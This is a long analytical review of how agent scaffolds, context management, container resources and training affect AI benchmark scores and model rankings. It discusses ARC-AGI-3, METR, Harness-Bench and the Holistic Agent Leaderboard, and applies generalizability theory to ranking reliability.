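ARC Prize wants to compare models across providers. If each provider brings its own context software, a ranking compares combinations of model and software, each with a hidden state that outsiders can't inspect. The foundation also worried from the start about scaffolds that contain their builders' insight into particular games. The Decoder described a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That is a strong reason to bar scaffolds written for particular games, but a much weaker reason to bar general features such as compaction, which contain no knowledge of particular games. ARC Prize also keeps its interface minimal because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

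The same interface can handicap some models more than others. In the Standard harness, a model that leaves its conclusions in hidden reasoning loses more than one that habitually writes them out, even if both play equally well. There was also some doubt about whether the interface had been identical in practice. The Decoder reported that the main dispute was over whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older kind of API that lacked features of Claude's. Comparison with human players doesn't settle how much context a model should keep. ARC Prize tries to give people and models the same test, and its human testers had no scratch pad, which is a reason not to let models save notes. But people can remember what they were thinking one move earlier, which models in the Standard harness can't do.

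The Standard harness gives every model the same software, which is the kind of neutrality a ranking needs, but its scores don't isolate the model's ability from the effects of memory. Adapter scores measure what a model achieves with its provider's support, so ranking them ranks systems. Neither score measures the model without a scaffold. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them separately, which seems right.

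### When the context runs out

Astra's results don't show whether better context management helps in general or only when a model would otherwise lose something it needs. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a more controlled test on coding tasks. Both versions of the scaffold used the same model weights, tasks and tools. In the control, the conversation grew until it no longer fit in the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once), and then the run stopped. In the treatment, the software began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. The software kept the newest four results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, within a limit that halved each time a result's age doubled.

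The treatment contained more than shortening. It also warned the model when it repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without an edit, and it headed off a few predictable command errors. Lewis therefore measured the effect of the whole package. These are the numbers of tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, solved on two benchmarks of real software issues:

| Benchmark | Context window (tokens) | Control | Treatment |
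|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

The package helped a great deal with a small window but made no visible difference to the number of tasks solved with a large one. Even with the package, the scaffold solved only 72 tasks with a small window, well short of the 102 it solved without the package and with a large window. Three other open-weight models also gained at the smallest window, from 22 to 53 tasks for Devstral but only from 16 to 25 for Nemotron.

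Part of the gain came from the control stopping when its window was full, while the treatment kept working and took about twice as many turns on the Verified tasks. A scaffold that dropped old messages and carried on, as many do, would have been a stronger baseline. Lewis also ran each task only once per version and tested the window sizes at different times, so the trend across windows is less reliable than the comparison within each row.

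Such an experiment works only if the limit takes effect. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an attempt to compare caps of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on tool output. Costs and token use hardly changed, and an earlier draft concluded that truncation did not cause the differences under study. But the saved logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether any output had reached the smaller cap, and the later version calls the test inconclusive. Lewis did record whether the limit took effect, and at the smallest window the software shortened something in 140 of the 169 runs, typically from about the tenth turn.

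This suggests checking whether a thin wrapper will ever fill the model's context window. A finding about how an agent manages context probably has little bearing on a product whose conversations end after a few thousand tokens. The ARC-AGI-3 results qualify this, because the Standard harness dropped the model's private reasoning after every move, regardless of how much room was left.

### Whether stronger models still need supplied procedures

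If models keep improving, they might organise their own notes and routines well enough not to need such scaffolding. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with agents built on Codex. All the agents could write files and run programs, so even the simplest was far from a bare model.

The baseline agent received a general instruction to keep working until the task was done. A second version, "Stop-and-report", told the model to stop and report when it was unsure. A script responded to the report only by reminding the model of the goal and telling it to continue. A third version also restarted the level automatically after a lost game instead of leaving that to the model, although the instructions already told the model when to restart. The last agent was specialised for ARC-AGI-3. It sorted observations by level and attempt and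 required the model to write an account of how the game works, but supplied no rules or solutions.

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 |

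The four agents rank in the same order in every row, so supplied procedures still helped the strongest model tested. The specialised agent's lead over Stop-and-report shrinks from 18.3 points in the first row to 6.9 in the last. This may not mean that stronger models need less help, because scores cannot exceed 100. As a share of the points Stop-and-report missed, the lead grows from 28% to 76%. Whether the procedures are becoming less valuable depends on which measure matters to the reader.

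The scripted restarts alone closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The model had the information and tools to restart levels properly, but it still did better when a script restarted them. A scaffold can therefore make reliable what a model can already do in principle.

Rodionov cautions that the agents that scored higher also used more computing, which the experiment did not hold equal. With GPT-5.5 at "high", the specialised agent cost about four and a half times as much as Stop-and-report, so extra inference may explain some of its lead. The averages come from two or three runs of the full set. The benefit of stopping to report mostly carried over to a set of maze games, but the differences were small and mixed on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work.

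In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. On the same games and at the same effort, it scored 89.6% in Rodionov's baseline agent and 97.9% in the specialised one. Different teams ran these tests, and Rodionov's agents had code, files and images of the grid, so the differences between these scores don't measure the effect of any one feature.

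### Three developers

For a developer whose product stores only the visible conversation and sends it back with each call, the Standard harness is the closer match. It may still overstate how well the product would do, because it lets the model save working notes and most chat products have no place for them. For example, the invoicing agent might work out, at the twelfth customer, that payments from "HL Trading" belong to Harlow. If its visible reply is only "Harlow has paid", a later call has no record of the reason and may treat the next such payment as unidentified. The 62.7% figure is a reason for caution about long tasks in which later steps depend on earlier conclusions, but it is not an estimate of how often such a product will succeed. The developer can test a simple remedy by asking the model to write those conclusions down.

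The adapter score is the better guide for a developer who switches on the provider's features. Her code may be as short as the first developer's, since retaining the reasoning with OpenAI means passing one ID. A thin wrapper can therefore be closer to the 99.9% configuration than to the 62.7% one, and you can't tell which from the length of its code. The score still doesn't mean that 99.9% of her own tasks will succeed. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, which managing a mailbox does not have.

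Neither score predicts much about how a model performs in single calls, where a harness has no earlier moves to keep or discard. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier puzzle benchmarks, are closer to this use because ARC Prize gives the model a puzzle and takes its answer directly, with no agent software. Looking only at ARC-AGI-3 could lead a developer to reject a model that solves most of these puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, but 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

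## Coding agents: elaborate scaffolds compared with simple loops

METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, runs most of its tests in two scaffolds it built itself. In February 2026, it tested whether commercial coding agents get more out of the same models, as people sometimes argue they would because their makers have worked so hard on them. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code nor GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex did clearly better than in METR's scaffolds.

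### Four control loops

ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, has the model take an action, read the result and repeat. Before each action, Triframe makes one model call for strategic advice, several in parallel to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the top-rated action.

Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main loop is also simple, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company also optimised its product for its own models, while METR did not optimise its scaffolds for any model family.

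METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Only the Opus comparison tests an elaborate product against a simple loop, because Triframe, METR's own scaffold, has a more complicated loop than Codex.

### METR's results

METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR modified the two products slightly to show the model how much of its budget remained. It also read transcripts of tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's scaffold, corrected some scoring errors, and checked all the runs for cheating.

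METR used bootstrapping to judge the differences, resampling its results many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed.

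Some of the products' behaviour was poorly suited to unattended work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, so a test without a user may understate their capabilities. It also left open whether GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5 for coding, would do better in Codex.

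None of this shows that the scaffolds are equally good. The 50.7% figure means that the estimated difference for Opus 4.5 is centred near zero, but it doesn't show how large the true difference could be. If two scaffolds each solved 10 of 20 tasks, each would lead in about half of the resamples, but a true gap of 30 points in either direction would still be compatible with the data. For GPT-5, the estimate favours Triframe, and METR may have had too few tasks to confirm it. Showing that the scaffolds are equivalent would require an equivalence test, which checks whether all the plausible differences fall within a margin fixed in advance.

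A later experiment gives a range for the difference. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. One was mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a command line. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
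|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

With GLM-5.3, mini-swe-agent's score minus Pi's has a 95% interval of −2.8 to +0.9 points, so neither is likely to have a large advantage. With Inkling, mini-swe-agent, the simple loop, beat Pi by 5.8 points. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly every task, so a better scaffold has little room to improve their scores.

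### A simple loop is still not a bare model

These results give some support for applying a success rate from an elaborate coding product to a short loop with a command-line tool, if the work is similar. They don't support applying it to a bare model, which can't run tests, read the error messages and try again. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimated scaffold effects against one standard scaffold. They caution that many of their results depend on that choice of baseline, and give a baseline without tool calls as an example of an alternative.

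Researchers rarely include a condition with no scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) includes one for a task in which models write methods for Django, a Python web framework. In SWE-agent, a coding scaffold, the model had to look for the file contents rather than being given them. A model fine-tuned for SWE-agent needed a limit of 75 steps there to match the scores that it and the untuned model reached without a scaffold. Removing a scaffold may therefore not lower scores when the prompt already contains what the model needs. It would lower them on a task that depends on running the code and seeing what breaks.

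### Studies that found larger differences

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, including business operations and software engineering. A smaller set of multimodal tasks brought the total to 20,454 runs. Each task has three to seven parts with weights that add up to 1, and the agent earns a part's weight only if its work passes every check for that part. For example, an agent that cleans sales data correctly but leaves the report incomplete loses the report's 0.21 and scores 0.79. A safety violation reduces the whole score to zero.

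For nine of the ten models, the mean score varied by between 5.0 and 9.5 points across scaffolds, on a scale of 0 to 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, it varied by 39.2 points. Much of the variation comes from a few poor combinations, as these four models show:

| Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Gap | Gap without Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenClaw, 73.1 | Nanobot, 66.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
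| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode, 70.3 | Nanobot, 61.8 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | OpenCode, 69.5 | Claude Code, 60.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode, 65.1 | Goose, 25.9 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Qwen's result in Goose is a clear model–scaffold interaction. Goose provides a command line and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. In the transcripts that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, 68 of them to "read" or "read_file". Other models read the files through the command line. The missing tool explains only part of the gap, because in Goose Qwen also tended to work out key decisions without ever writing the plan to carry them out.

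The scaffold can also affect how often a model fully completes a task more than it affects the mean score. With GLM-5.3, mean scores in OpenCode and Codex differed by only 1.8 points, but the model earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex. This gap is the largest of many possible comparisons, and each pairing of model and scaffold ran only once per task, so it may overstate the true difference. When Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others, the full-credit rate was 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than with a single shared scaffold, and the mean score hardly changed.

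An often-cited example from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They began with a scaffold that had one command-line tool and let software improve it over ten rounds. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted every task at least twice, a second agent analysed the successes and failures, and a third edited the scaffold. The editing agent had to predict which tasks each edit would fix, and the software undid edits that the next round's results did not support. The pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues also tested other scaffolds, and added individual parts of the finished scaffold to the original one:

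| Scaffold | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | 47.2% |
| Terminus-2 | 62.9% |
| Original, one tool | 69.7% |
| Codex | 71.9% |
| Original plus new system prompt | 67.4% |
| Original plus new middleware (code that runs between steps) | 71.9% |
| Original plus new tools | 73.0% |
| Original plus new memory | 75.3% |
| All four changes | 77.0% |

Codex beat the one-tool scaffold by about two tasks, which fits METR's result. OpenCode did far worse than the one-tool scaffold here, but it had the highest overall mean in Harness-Bench and did well in the experiment by Dan and colleagues. A scaffold's poor result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another.

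The 7.3-point rise probably overstates the improvement, because Lin and colleagues chose the best version on the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished scaffold raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks in 500. On the original 89 tasks, it raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points at reasoning settings above and below the one used in the search. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a step budget and time limit that the search had fitted to one setting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, with equal computing budgets, this kind of automatic editing did no better than making several attempts at each task.

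### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the harness card, cite the rise from 69.7% to 77.0% in support of a broad thesis. They argue that on long tasks, and among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They define this with two variances, where B(M, H) is the score of model M in scaffold H:

HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across scaffolds

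MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across models

The formal thesis is that HV is often comparable to or larger than MV, and may dominate it. In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On average, HV was 7.8 times MV.

The design of the experiment favoured a high ratio. Zhang and colleagues picked models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which keeps MV small. They also built the scaffolds to differ sharply. The simplest has no retries and no context compression, while the fullest checks the model's work at every step and can return to earlier states. They do not claim that the ratio is universal, and the same formulas give much lower ratios for the published scores of the other two experiments:

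| Experiment | Average HV | Average MV | HV / MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset, 3 models × 3 scaffolds | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Harness-Bench general tasks, 8 models × 7 scaffolds | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 3 models × 3 scaffolds | 3.7 | 16.8 | 0.2 |

The Harness-Bench row leaves out the two weakest models because the thesis covers only models of similar ability. In the last row, Inkling, the weakest model, accounts for most of both variances, which would each be below 0.5 without it. Chance differences between runs add to both HV and MV, which pushes their ratio towards 1 when the real effects are small.

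This evidence fits the cautious version of the thesis, that scaffolds and models often matter about equally, better than the claim that scaffolds usually matter more. The size of the scaffold effect relative to the model effect also depends heavily on the choice of models. If two models score nearly the same, any difference between scaffolds looks large by comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also cite results from the original SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR found no comparable advantage for Claude Code over ReAct with the same model. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and different simple scaffolds. The SWE-bench Pro scores are now mainly of historical interest, since Dan and colleagues have repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. They also report that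 SWE-bench Verified, the source of the 100 tasks above, can no longer measure frontier capability, because leading models had reached its ceiling and some of its older problems might have been in their training data.

### Similar success at different cost

Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ in cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. They divided all the tokens that a combination used, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved:

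| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, pass rates differ by at most 8 points, and with 50 tasks most of these differences could easily be chance. Token use differs by a factor of about 40.

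That factor is probably too high. Goose's count for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 per turn over 18 turns. That is implausibly low, because every turn normally resends the instructions and the conversation so far. OpenHands-SDK used about 16,000 tokens per turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's count from a different kind of record. They acknowledge that accounting may contribute to the gap, though they consider the overall ratio robust. On the Harness-Bench tasks, Yao and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with 331,000 tokens per task for OpenCode and 249,000 for Goose.

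The evidence is better for twofold or threefold differences in token use or cost. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. The research centre imec reports in *Does your harness matter more than your model?* that the choice of scaffold and model can double the cost of a solved coding task from $0.35 to $0.70, although the scaffold affected success less than imec expected. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

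Token counts can also be a poor measure of cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode used 2.3 times as many tokens as Goose but cost only 8% more, presumably because providers charge much less for repeated text they have cached.

A finding about success rates can therefore transfer to another scaffold even when a finding about token use does not. If a team measures a model in Pi and then moves it to a simpler loop, the success rate may hold, but the token budget may be wrong by a factor of two. A simpler scaffold won't necessarily use fewer tokens, either. Nanobot's developers describe it as ultra-lightweight, but it used more tokens per task than any other scaffold in Harness-Bench.

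The scaffold may also change how an agent fails. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenHands-SDK settled on a plausible but wrong solution in 6 runs with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax, while Goose and OpenCode never did. This difference would matter to someone checking the agent's work even if the pass rates were identical.

### Models trained inside a particular scaffold

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning inside a scaffold. The model attempts a task, a test scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways the resulting habits can depend on the scaffold. A model may become tied to one format for tool calls, to the order in which the scaffold presents earlier steps, or to when the scaffold prompts it to reflect or stop. A high score in the training scaffold would then reflect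 the combination of model and scaffold, and the model might not reproduce it even in a thin wrapper with equivalent tools.

There is good evidence that this happens in some open models. *Orchard* (2026) reports that Scale-SWE, which was trained in a single scaffold, produced only invalid output in any other. In a scaffold that none of the tested models had been trained in, OpenSWE-32B solved none of the tasks, while Orchard's own model solved 20.1%. Orchard's developers were comparing their model with its rivals, but even if they chose favourable tasks, that would hardly explain a complete failure. *DCAS* (2026) found that every untuned model's scores varied less across scaffolds than those of any fine-tuned model, and concluded that training caused the differences.

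Other results are harder to interpret. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev beat the model it was built from by 3.4 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 0.4 in OpenHands SDK, and the researchers could not isolate the cause. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that adapts the scaffold while training the model. Removing the adapted tools and other additions afterwards lowered the pass rate by up to 7.7 points. The trained model benefited from those additions, but a model without the joint training might have benefited just as much.

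Training in a scaffold does not always produce this dependence. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a model's gains from reinforcement learning also appeared in two scaffolds not used in training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities transfer well across eight configurations, though the developers were evaluating their own product. The KAT-Coder report recommends varying the scaffold during training so that the model learns to solve the task instead of learning one interface.

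The idea that the leading commercial models depend strongly on their makers' scaffolds remains a conjecture. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage over ReAct. In Harness-Bench, Codex ranked fifth or sixth of the seven scaffolds for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models on general tasks, though it was the best for two of the three on the 26 multimodal tasks. But Yao and colleagues cite AgencyBench, which found that proprietary models do best in their makers' own systems. Qwen's repeated requests for a "read_file" tool look like a habit from training, but nobody has traced them to training. A proper test would take versions of the same model from before and after training in its maker's scaffold and compare them across several scaffolds, but outsiders rarely have access to both versions.

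### The computer that the agent works on

Scores can change even when the model and scaffold stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the resources of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agent runs its commands. Scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and most generous resource settings, almost as much as Lin and colleagues gained by redesigning their scaffold.

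The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. Allowing up to three times those resources cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but did not raise the score significantly, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the agent began to solve tasks by methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a full set of data-science tools, which exhausts a small container's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so the resource limit partly determines which model scores higher.

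The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers documented and matched their configurations. Codex's 2.2-point lead over the one-tool scaffold is below that threshold.

Container limits cannot affect a bare model, because it runs no commands, but they can affect a thin wrapper that lets the model run code. For example, a model that begins by installing large packages may pass every test on a developer's server and then run out of memory on a customer's smaller machine.

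## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: do model rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Developers often use agent leaderboards to choose a model. If model A scores higher than model B in one scaffold, a developer may pick A for a product with quite different software around it. The developer is then assuming that A will stay ahead of B, which is more modest than assuming that A's score will carry over. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), maintained by researchers at Princeton University, can be used to test whether such rankings hold, because many of its models have attempted the same tasks in two or three scaffolds.

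### Uneven coverage

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, started with nine benchmarks and nine models. They found that only two of the benchmarks already had results for four or more of those models in the same scaffold, so most published scores were hard to compare. Their first set of 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. For most benchmarks, they used a scaffold that other researchers had built for that benchmark. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts for reproducing the results of scientific papers, which is what CORE-Bench tests. On some benchmarks they also used a "generalist" scaffold of their own, in which, as Gundlach and colleagues describe it, the model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the web.

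The leaderboard has grown since then. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 HAL runs with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Models | Scaffolds | Model–scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web research | 33 | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 34 | 3 | 56 |
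| GAIA | Questions that need several tools | 165 | 21 | 2 | 34 |
| Online Mind2Web | Errands on live websites | 300 | 13 | 2 | 23 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 17 | 3 | 37 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | 19 | 2 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Real software issues | 50 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| USACO | Olympiad programming | 307 | 13 | 2 | 14 |

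The data contain 287 of the 438 model-scaffold pairs that would exist if every model had run in every scaffold available for its benchmark. The missing pairs are unevenly spread. On USACO only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, and on SWE-bench Verified Mini only two of the 24 did. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score there comes from a good scaffold or an easy benchmark. However, nine models appear on every benchmark and the generalist scaffold appears on eight, so a statistical model can link the results.

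The τ-bench data may also be flawed. Kapoor and colleagues excluded a scaffold that supplies worked examples because data leakage had invalidated its results. Hardy and colleagues list a scaffold of the same kind among the three they analysed, so leaked data may have affected their τ-bench estimates unless someone had fixed the scaffold in the meantime.

### Signal, noise and the object of measurement

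Hardy and colleagues use *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. Suppose several examiners mark pupils' essays on several topics, and a school wants to rank the pupils. A strict examiner who takes five marks off every essay lowers all the scores but leaves the order unchanged. An examiner who prefers long essays is a bigger problem, because that preference helps some pupils more than others, and a different examiner might have ranked the pupils differently.

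In this theory, the pupils are the *object of measurement*, the things one wants to tell apart. Topics and examiners are *facets*, conditions that could have been different. The analysis splits the variation in marks into *variance components*, one for each source. A source can be a single factor, such as the examiners' general strictness, or an interaction, such as the tendency of particular examiners to favour particular pupils. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in the final averages that comes from real differences between the objects of measurement, leaving out anything that shifts all of them equally.

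On an agent leaderboard, models correspond to pupils, tasks to topics and scaffolds to examiners. A scaffold can change the models' order only if it helps some models more than others, which is a model–scaffold interaction. Whether that interaction is signal or noise depends on what someone wants to rank. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B did badly in Goose, partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose lacks. A firm choosing between finished products needs to know this, so the interaction is signal for ranking systems. It is noise for someone who wants to know how good Qwen is across scaffolds, because the problem would disappear in a scaffold that has the tool.

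### The reliability of a model ranking

Each result in the HAL data is a pass or a fail, so Hardy and colleagues model the log-odds of success. A model with an even chance on a task has log-odds of 0, and log-odds of 1 correspond to a chance of about 73%. On this scale, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

R_model = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_e/(t × s))

- **V_M** is the variance between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds.
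- **V_MT** is the model–task interaction: some models do especially well on some tasks.
- **V_MS** is the model–scaffold interaction.
- **V_e** is the residual, which covers chance in a single attempt and any special fit between one model, one task and one scaffold. HAL has few repeated attempts, so nobody can separate these. The statistical model fixes the residual at π²/3, or about 3.29.
- **t** is the number of tasks, and **s** is the number of scaffolds in which each model attempts them.

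Adding tasks reduces only the terms divided by t. Suppose an invented leaderboard has V_M = 1, V_MS = 0.5, V_MT = 0.4 and V_e = 3.29. With one scaffold and 100 tasks, the denominator is 1 + 0.004 + 0.5 + 0.033, and the reliability is 0.65. With 1,000 tasks it rises only to 0.67, which is the limit for one scaffold because V_MS/s stays at 0.5. If the models instead attempt the original 100 tasks in three scaffolds, which takes 300 runs per model rather than 1,000, V_MS/s falls to 0.167 and the reliability reaches 0.85.

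A ranking of complete systems uses a different formula, with V_S for the scaffolds' average effects and V_ST for the scaffold–task interaction:

R_system = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_e)/t)

The model–scaffold interaction now appears in the numerator. In the invented example, if V_S = 0.3 and V_ST = 0.4, 100 tasks give a system reliability of 0.98. The same results can therefore rank systems almost perfectly but models only moderately well.

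Reliability is the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the average scores the models would get across all such tasks and scaffolds. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a reliability of 0.65 means the leaderboard puts about 80% of pairs of models in the right order.

### Reliability on the nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each. These are the medians:

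| Benchmark | System reliability | Model reliability | Model reliability with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
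| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

System reliability is high on every benchmark, from 0.935 to 0.994, but model reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. By the same conversion as before, that range corresponds to putting about 63% to 87% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The largest gain in model reliability from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more would hardly help.

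More scaffolds would probably make the model rankings more reliable. The published model reliabilities closely match what the formula gives when s = 1, so they appear to describe rankings from a single scaffold. If they do, GAIA's limit of 0.325 would rise to about 0.59 with three scaffolds of the kind HAL samples.

Some of the low values are weaker evidence than others that scaffolds reorder models. On USACO, only one model ran in both scaffolds, which gives almost no information about interactions, so the estimate mostly reflects a lack of data. Reliability also depends on which models are included. If they are nearly equal in ability, V_M is small and even a minor interaction can reorder them. CORE-Bench Hard has the widest range of accuracies, which helps explain why it has the highest reliability. SciCode's 0.811 needs caution because every model there scored below 10%, and Hardy and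 colleagues find that the log-odds scale gives higher reliabilities than raw percentages when many scores are that low.

### How often two scaffolds agree

*Inter-scaffold reliability* comes closest to the developer's question. It is the expected correlation between the models' scores in two scaffolds drawn at random from the same population, on the same tasks:

R_inter = (V_M + V_MT/t) / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS + V_e/t)

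The model–task interaction counts as agreement here because both scaffolds use the same tasks. The estimates run from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which correspond to agreement on roughly 55% and 82% of pairs. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. They don't overlap, so the data support a difference between the two benchmarks, but two scaffolds for Online Mind2Web could agree about as often as chance or moderately well.

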